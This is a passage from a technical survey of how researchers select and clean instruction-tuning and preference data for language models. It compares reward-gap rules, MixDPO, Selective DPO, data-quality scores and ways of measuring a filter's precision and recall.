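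Pairing a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean with a rejected one two below usually worked best. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this gave a length-adjusted win rate of 48.2 percent, about 3 points higher than pairing the best and worst of all 200 responses. When the rejected response was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was only 34.6 percent. Too narrow a gap lowered the win rate much more than too wide a gap did.

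AIR found the reverse. Training on pairs with score gaps of 2 or 3 beat training on gaps of 1 by 1.29 points on average and gaps of 4 or more by 5.42. On Arena-Hard, the differences were 0.2 and 11.8. A likely reason is that AIR's responses came from a pool of models, while all of Xiao and colleagues' came from the model they were training. On AIR's scale, a gap of 4 or more means that the rejected response scored at most 5, so these pairs probably relied heavily on the weakest models. A model can learn to avoid their obvious mistakes without learning to choose between two competent answers.

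Xiao and colleagues propose taking the chosen response from all the samples but the rejected one from only five. With this method, performance rose fairly steadily up to 200 samples. At 400 samples, the win rate was 49.1 percent, compared with 42.0 for the ordinary best-and-worst rule. But an earlier study had reported 48.2 percent with five samples, so using 80 times as many responses may add less than a point. Xiao and colleagues describe the worst of five as a stand-in for a response two standard deviations below the mean. Under their bell-curve model, it averages only 1.2 below, which suggests that avoiding extreme rejected responses matters more than choosing one at an exact position.

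### Narrow gaps under another training objective

A pair with two good responses gives DPO little contrast to learn from, but either response could be a good target for SFT. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, used this idea to keep pairs that other curators discard. They measured the gap between responses with UltraFeedback's ratings, which differ by less than 1 point in about half the pairs. When they ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of three gap ranges, the pairs with the narrowest gaps produced the worst model.

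Their method, MixDPO, runs DPO on the wider-gap pairs, starting with the widest, and then SFT on the chosen responses from the 7,387 pairs with gaps below 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 14.4, compared with 9.4 for DPO on all the pairs. After the same first stage, SFT on the narrow-gap pairs also gave a higher length-adjusted win rate than dropping them or continuing with DPO.

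The advantage depends on the cutoff and the benchmark. Raising the cutoff from 0.5 to 1 reduced the win rate to 6.5, and raising it to 1.5 reduced it to 3.8, both worse than ordinary DPO. MixDPO also scored lower than ordinary DPO on Arena-Hard, at 16.6 versus 20.4. The comparison doesn't show that narrow-gap pairs have special value, because SFT on chosen responses from other pairs might have helped as much. Pang and colleagues note that the SFT stage counteracts overlong answers, and a length-adjusted measure rewards that correction.

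SFT depends on the chosen responses being good. In the delta learning experiments, SFT on weak chosen responses clearly made the model worse. A curator could therefore use DPO for pairs of weak responses that differ clearly in quality, and SFT for strong responses that hardly differ. There is little reason to keep a pair of weak responses with nearly equal scores for either method.

Gao and colleagues developed Selective DPO from their work on difficult examples, and it drops the pairs with the highest losses. A high loss means a small or negative margin, so the method in effect keeps the existing labels and removes pairs with low gaps, using DPO-trained models instead of a reward model to measure them. Yeh and Li treat a low gap as a sign that the pair is unclean, whereas Gao and colleagues think the pair is too hard for the model.

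Their evidence is that models learn pairs in a consistent order. They trained four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on ten random subsets each, and recorded when each run began to consistently rank each of 300 test pairs correctly. The order was similar across runs and across models. Difficulty therefore depends partly on the pair itself, which contradicts the strongest form of the view that examples have no fixed quality. It also depends on the model, since a 7-billion-parameter model gained less from a difficulty ranking made by a 3-billion-parameter model than from its own.

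The two studies' results differ on how much training order matters and whether Selective DPO beats ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues found that nearly all the benefit came from excluding hard pairs, while Pang and colleagues found that sorting the pairs from easy to hard also helped. In Gao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO beat ordinary DPO by 6.7 points in length-adjusted win rate. When Pang and colleagues reran the comparison with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Selective DPO scored 8.9, compared with 9.4 for ordinary DPO.

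Without the length adjustment, Selective DPO scored 30.4 to 16.8 in the rerun. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their method favors longer responses, so some of its apparent advantage may come from length.

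## How could the quality of one example be defined and checked?

Inspecting a pair with a low reward gap may not settle two curators' disagreement about it, because researchers mean different things by a good example.

One definition is a written standard. An example is good if it obeys stated rules, for instance that the prompt has an answer and that every factual claim in the response is true. Another definition relies on ratings, so an example is good if people or LLM judges score it highly. The third is training value, the improvement that the example brings to the model:

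$$u(d) = f(S \cup \{d\}) - f(S)$$

Here $S$ is the rest of the training data, and $f(S)$ is the benchmark score of a model trained on $S$.

### Four hard cases

The invented examples below separate the three definitions. The entries are likely outcomes, since nobody has measured them.

| Example | Written standard | Ratings | Training value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "my code doesn't work, help", with no code attached. The assistant asks to see it. | Depends on whether the rules allow vague prompts | Low for the prompt, high for the reply | Useful in real chats, invisible on benchmarks with clear questions |
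| "What is the capital of Australia?" "Canberra." | Passes | High for accuracy, low for detail | Small, with only a word or two to learn from |
| A user asks how to get into a former partner's email. The assistant declines and explains why. | Passes under most safety policies | High for safety, low for helpfulness | Raises safety scores, may lower others |
| A fluent history of the Eiffel Tower that dates its completion to 1899 instead of 1889 | Fails | High, unless the judge checks the date | May be positive, because the rest is well written |

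Written standards differ most on how to treat the vague prompt. A rule that every prompt must be answerable would exclude it, but real users send such prompts, and the reply is the kind most developers want.

Ratings depend on the judge's instructions. The LLM-jp-4 filter requires top marks for detail, which "Canberra" would probably not get.

Training value is closest to what developers want, but it depends on the model and the other data, and nobody can measure it for a single example. Suppose one example raises a benchmark score by 0.001 points, and scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The difference would reach two standard errors only after about 720,000 runs with the example and as many without it.

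A written standard is the most practical of the three for finding defects, because one curator can apply it to a single example and another can check the judgment. However, an example can satisfy every rule and still teach the model nothing.

### Answer length and training value

Researchers can estimate training value for large groups of examples. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, tested how well four simple measures predict it:

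- length, the number of tokens in the prompt and response together
- response ratio, the number of response tokens divided by the number of prompt tokens
- semantic density, which is higher when the response uses rarer words
- alignment, the similarity in meaning between prompt and response, according to a small embedding model

They ranked the examples by each measure, split each ranking into three bins with about the same total number of tokens, and trained a separate model on each bin. With two base models (Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two datasets, this made 48 runs. The datasets, Natural Instructions and FLAN, turn existing language tasks into prompts with answers. They used a random tenth of each, or about 275,000 examples.

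They measured each model's perplexity on validation answers, and had Claude Sonnet 5 grade its responses to 100 validation prompts from 1 to 10. Response ratio was the most consistent predictor. In all four combinations of model and dataset, its top bin gave the lowest perplexity and grades toward the upper end. The grades were much weaker evidence because the bins' confidence intervals overlapped heavily.

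Alignment also looked useful on Natural Instructions, but on FLAN the middle bin beat the top one. On Natural Instructions, 48.7 percent of the examples with the highest response ratios were in the top alignment bin. On FLAN, 49.2 percent of such examples were in the middle bin and only 20 percent were in the top one. Alignment may therefore have seemed to work only where it picked out examples with long answers.

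Necula and colleagues tested this with a cross-ablation of 24 more runs. They removed the examples with the highest response ratios and sorted the rest into new bins by alignment. They also removed the examples with the highest alignment and sorted the rest by response ratio. With Qwen on FLAN, the middle alignment bin lost its advantage once the high-ratio examples were removed. Removing the high-alignment examples hardly changed the results for response ratio. This is good evidence that response ratio caused the odd result for alignment.

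The researchers' explanation is incomplete, and they acknowledge that it covers only alignment. On FLAN, 52.5 percent of the high-ratio examples were in the top bin for semantic density, yet that bin didn't have the lowest perplexity.

The number of answer tokens in each bin may also explain the main result. The bins had equal numbers of tokens overall, but a model learns mostly from the answer tokens. On Natural Instructions, the median prompt and answer had 134.5 and 9 tokens in the top bin, compared with 162.5 and 1 in the other two. By these medians, answers made up about 6 percent of the top bin and 0.6 percent of the others, so the top bin had roughly ten times as many answer tokens as either of them. On FLAN the difference was about fourteenfold. Comparing bins with equal numbers of answer tokens would show whether high-ratio examples are better in any other way.

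The study used a single random seed for each run, so its very narrow confidence intervals for perplexity leave out the variation between training runs. The runs covered only early training on a tenth of the data. Low perplexity also means only that a model predicts the dataset's own answers well, including any wrong ones.

Necula and colleagues don't recommend response ratio as a universal filter, because it can undervalue short, correct answers. For example, it would favor the false history of the Eiffel Tower over "Canberra". In FLAN, a request to write a positive Yelp review has a high ratio, while a prompt that includes a long review and asks about its sentiment has a low one, even though both answers can be perfect.

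### Whether the prompt determines the response

Many prompts combine an instruction with a text to apply it to. Kadasi, Upperwal and Singh (2026), in *Task-Specificity Score*, ask whether the response would still make sense if the instruction were different. For an instruction $i$, a text $t$ and a response $y$, the score is

$$\text{TSS} = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid i, t)}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi(y \mid i_k, t)}$$

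where $\pi$ is the probability under a fixed language model. Another model writes the alternative instructions $i_1, \dots, i_K$ after seeing the text but not the response. The experiments used four alternatives.

Suppose the text is a restaurant review, the instruction asks for its sentiment, and the response is "Positive". The response has a probability of 0.6 under this instruction. Under the four alternative instructions, one of which asks about the reviewer's mood, its probabilities are 0.5, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The alternatives average 0.175, so the score is log(0.6/0.175), or 1.2.

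The basic score partly measures length, so long responses can score far higher than short ones. If each of the 50 tokens in a French translation is twice as likely under the true instruction as under any alternative, the score is 50 × 0.69, or about 35. A second version, TSS++, uses average log probability per token instead. It also compares the true instruction only with the alternatives that fit the response best, and adds a term that favors responses to which the model assigns high probability.

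Kadasi and colleagues tested both versions on three datasets and three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. They compared random selection with methods based on task specificity, perplexity and the IFD ratio, using the total score on four benchmarks. With 5 percent of the data selected, a task-specificity method scored highest in eight of the nine dataset-model pairs and random selection in the other. At 15 percent, task specificity scored highest in five pairs, random selection in two, and perplexity or the IFD ratio in two.

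The gains were small. At 5 percent, the winning method beat random selection by an average of 0.7 points on the four benchmarks combined, or less than 0.2 points per benchmark. The comparison also favored the new score, because the researchers tested four versions of it against one random baseline and picked the winner after seeing the results. Two of the four versions weighted examples instead of dropping them. According to the paper's setup, these versions used the full dataset, so their models may have trained on far more data than the random baseline did.

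The score identifies a real weakness in some examples, since a generic reply to a vague prompt would fit many other prompts. But a stock refusal would also fit many harmful requests, and "Canberra" would fit several questions about Australia. Changing 1889 to 1899 would barely affect the score, and Kadasi and colleagues say it doesn't guarantee factual accuracy.

### When sampled answers differ

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence*, favor prompts that a model answers in many different ways. They sample five answers from the model they are about to train, at a high temperature, which makes the sampling more random. They turn each answer into a vector $v_k$ of length 1 from the model's internal activations, then compute

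$$D = 1 - \Big\|\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\Big\|^2, \qquad I = 1 - \frac{\gamma_1}{\sum_j \gamma_j}$$

$D$ measures how far apart the answers are. The values $\gamma_j$ are the amounts of variation in each independent direction, largest first, so $I$ is high when the answers differ in several ways. The final score is $0.6D + 0.4I$.

If three of the five answers are identical and the other two share a perpendicular direction, $D$ is 0.48. All the variation lies along one line, so $I$ is zero and the score is 0.29. Five mutually perpendicular answers have a $D$ of 0.8, an $I$ of 0.75 and a score of 0.78. The method therefore ranks five unrelated answers well above a clean split between two answers. Five unrelated answers can come from a request for a story or from a prompt that nobody understands.

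The researchers grouped the prompts by topic and selected the highest-scoring ones in each group, 10,000 in total. They trained on these prompts with the dataset's existing responses, which are not used to compute the score. Across three datasets and two models, with five seeds each, the method had the highest average in every case. It beat random selection by 2.3 to 6.5 points and the best other filter by 0.8 to 1.5.

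The method is very sensitive to its settings. On one dataset it scored 50.85 with five sampled answers, 46.79 with seven and 45.72 with ten, while random selection scored 46.06. More samples should measure the spread more accurately, so the decline is hard to explain if spread is what makes a prompt valuable. Li and colleagues suggest that extra samples add stylistic noise. The default settings still came first in the other five comparisons, so luck probably doesn't explain the whole result.

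They also acknowledge that answers may differ because the prompt is ambiguous, but that wasn't the usual cause in this dataset. GPT-4o rated high-scoring prompts as more precise on average (8.64 out of 10) than low-scoring ones (8.02).

AIR keeps prompts whose responses get similar scores, and RIP discards prompts with a large reward gap between responses. Both appear to conflict with choosing prompts whose answers diverge. Much of the conflict disappears because answer divergence measures differences in content, while AIR and RIP measure differences in quality. For example, five good stories can differ completely in content and all score 8, so their prompt would pass both kinds of test.

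The training methods also differ. In SFT, a prompt that the model answers inconsistently may be useful because the dataset supplies a response to imitate. But AIR and RIP build preference pairs from the sampled answers, so a wide spread in quality means some of the training data is poor.

Researchers disagree about spread even for preference data. Guo and colleagues, who favor prompts with high preference variance, prove that the DPO gradient for a prompt is at most a constant times $\text{PVar}^{1/3}$. A prompt with almost no variance therefore can't change the model much. But the bound limits only the size of the update, and a large update does more harm when the label is wrong.

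Their example of a valuable prompt is "How to hack a computer?", to which a model's responses can range from compliance to refusal. The rule from He and colleagues would probably drop this prompt because the responses' scores differ widely. But a model that sometimes complies needs to be trained on a pair whose chosen response is a good refusal.

### Counting mistakes without an answer key

These studies judge a selection method mainly by the model trained on the data it selects, which doesn't show how many sound examples the method removed or how many defects it missed. Yeh and Li acknowledge that they couldn't count either in their own benchmark, because nobody knows which pairs in the four datasets are really bad. They call for a benchmark with partly verified labels.

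A second model can check the first, but only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a dataset contains 100 false answers and two independent checkers each find 70. They should have about 49 in common, so a curator can estimate the total as 70 × 70/49 = 100. If the checkers are closely related models that miss the same errors, they may find the same 70. The estimate is then 70 × 70/70 = 70, and the curator wrongly concludes that the checkers found every false answer.

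The same risk arises when related models filter the data and evaluate the result. In PrefCleanBench, GPT-4o was both a filter and a judge. People who compared 50 pairs of answers largely agreed with its verdicts, but those answers came from a model trained on uncleaned data and one trained on data the committee had cleaned. The check therefore couldn't show whether GPT-4o favors models trained on data it filtered itself. The ratings for answer divergence have a similar weakness, since GPT-4o graded examples whose responses came from GPT-4.

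People sometimes review the examples that a filter flags. For *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), a study of models' factual knowledge, the researchers reviewed 237 facts that were flagged because four leading models had all failed at least one question about each. Only 43 of the facts were of low quality, so automatic removal would have discarded 194 sound ones. The researchers also checked 50 facts where three of the four models had been wrong, and found 3 errors. This method can't catch a wrong reference answer that the models also give, because their answers would be marked correct.

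### A partly verified benchmark

Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, offers a working model from a related task, removing training problems that duplicate test questions. The study tested eight removal rules on 16 collections of mathematics problems. Two reviewers labeled 594 pairs of training and test problems without seeing the rules' results, and could answer "uncertain". They agreed on 89.4 percent of the pairs, and a third review settled the rest. Xin set aside three collections and some of the test questions to test the rules on unfamiliar data.

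Xin reports precision, the share of flagged items that are truly defective, and recall, the share of defective items that the rule flags. On the pairs set aside, a rule that flagged any pair with a text similarity of at least 0.80 had 99 percent recall but only 16 percent precision. Exact matching had 100 percent precision but only 7 percent recall. A rule that combined text matching with an LLM judge's verdicts had 98 percent precision and 98 percent recall. These recall figures cover only candidate pairs from an earlier search, so they leave out duplicates that the search missed.

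In a separate sample of 80 training problems, Xin had reviewers examine every proposed match before counting a removal as false, because a problem might differ from one test question but duplicate another. Of the 59 problems that the 0.80 rule removed, the reviewers judged 52 to be distinct from every proposed match and were uncertain about 2.

Preference pairs also need separate verdicts on the prompt, each response and the label, because a pair with a correct label may still have an unanswerable prompt. Reviewers would have to note the rule or evidence behind each verdict. Several people should judge each pair, and the benchmark should keep their individual votes so that users can tell a disputed label from a wrong one. It should also include sound examples that filters tend to reject, such as short answers and good refusals.

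Programs can check some aspects of an example's quality. *It Takes Workflows to Evolve Better Workflows* ran the reference solution to each coding problem and kept only problems whose solutions passed their own tests.

The sample must also include examples that no filter flagged. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of 100,000 examples, and reviewers check 500 flagged and 500 unflagged ones. They find 300 defects among the flagged examples and 10 among the unflagged. This suggests about 6,000 defects in all 10,000 flagged examples and 1,800 in the 90,000 unflagged ones, so the filter's recall is about 77 percent. Using the raw review counts, 300 of 310, would give 97 percent because reviewers checked a much smaller share of the unflagged examples. Xin corrects for this by giving each reviewed pair a weight based on its chance of selection.

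In another invented example, reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen preference pairs and find one defect in each of 250. A filter flags 260 pairs and gives one reason for each.

| Defect | Pairs with it | Flagged for it | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable prompt | 80 | 100 | 60 | 60% | 75% |
| False fact in the chosen response | 60 | 20 | 15 | 75% | 25% |
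| Wrong label | 90 | 120 | 72 | 60% | 80% |
| Both responses harmful | 20 | 20 | 18 | 90% | 90% |
| All | 250 | 260 | 165 | 63% | 66% |

The filter's overall recall is 66 percent, but it misses three-quarters of the false facts. A developer of a medical assistant might reject the filter for that reason, while a developer who cares mainly about harmful responses might accept it.

The right precision figure also depends on what the curator does with the flagged pairs. Suppose the filter flagged the remaining 20 unanswerable prompts as wrong labels, and all its other mistakes fell on sound pairs. If the curator removes every flagged pair, 185 of the 260 removals are justified, for a precision of 71 percent. If the curator instead flips the 120 suspect labels, 72 pairs improve, 20 still have an unanswerable prompt, and 28 sound pairs get wrong labels.

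Such a benchmark requires a lot of reviewing because defects are rare. With only 60 false facts, the recall of 25 percent has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 290 false facts, and reviewers would have to verify about 4,800 pairs to find that many at the same rate.

A benchmark takes less work to build if its defects are planted. *Evian* (2026) describes one with 300,000 examples for models that read images. A language model rewrote the responses to introduce errors of logic or fact, or mismatches with the image. Because the researchers know where each planted error is, they can count how many a filter misses. But planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, and the original examples may contain unknown defects. A filter that correctly flags one of those defects would appear to make a mistake. A good benchmark would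 therefore report results for planted and natural defects separately.

With several thousand verified pairs, researchers could also train models on sets that differ only in how many false facts or wrong labels they contain. This would show how much each kind of defect harms a model, and whether examples that fail a written standard also have low training value.
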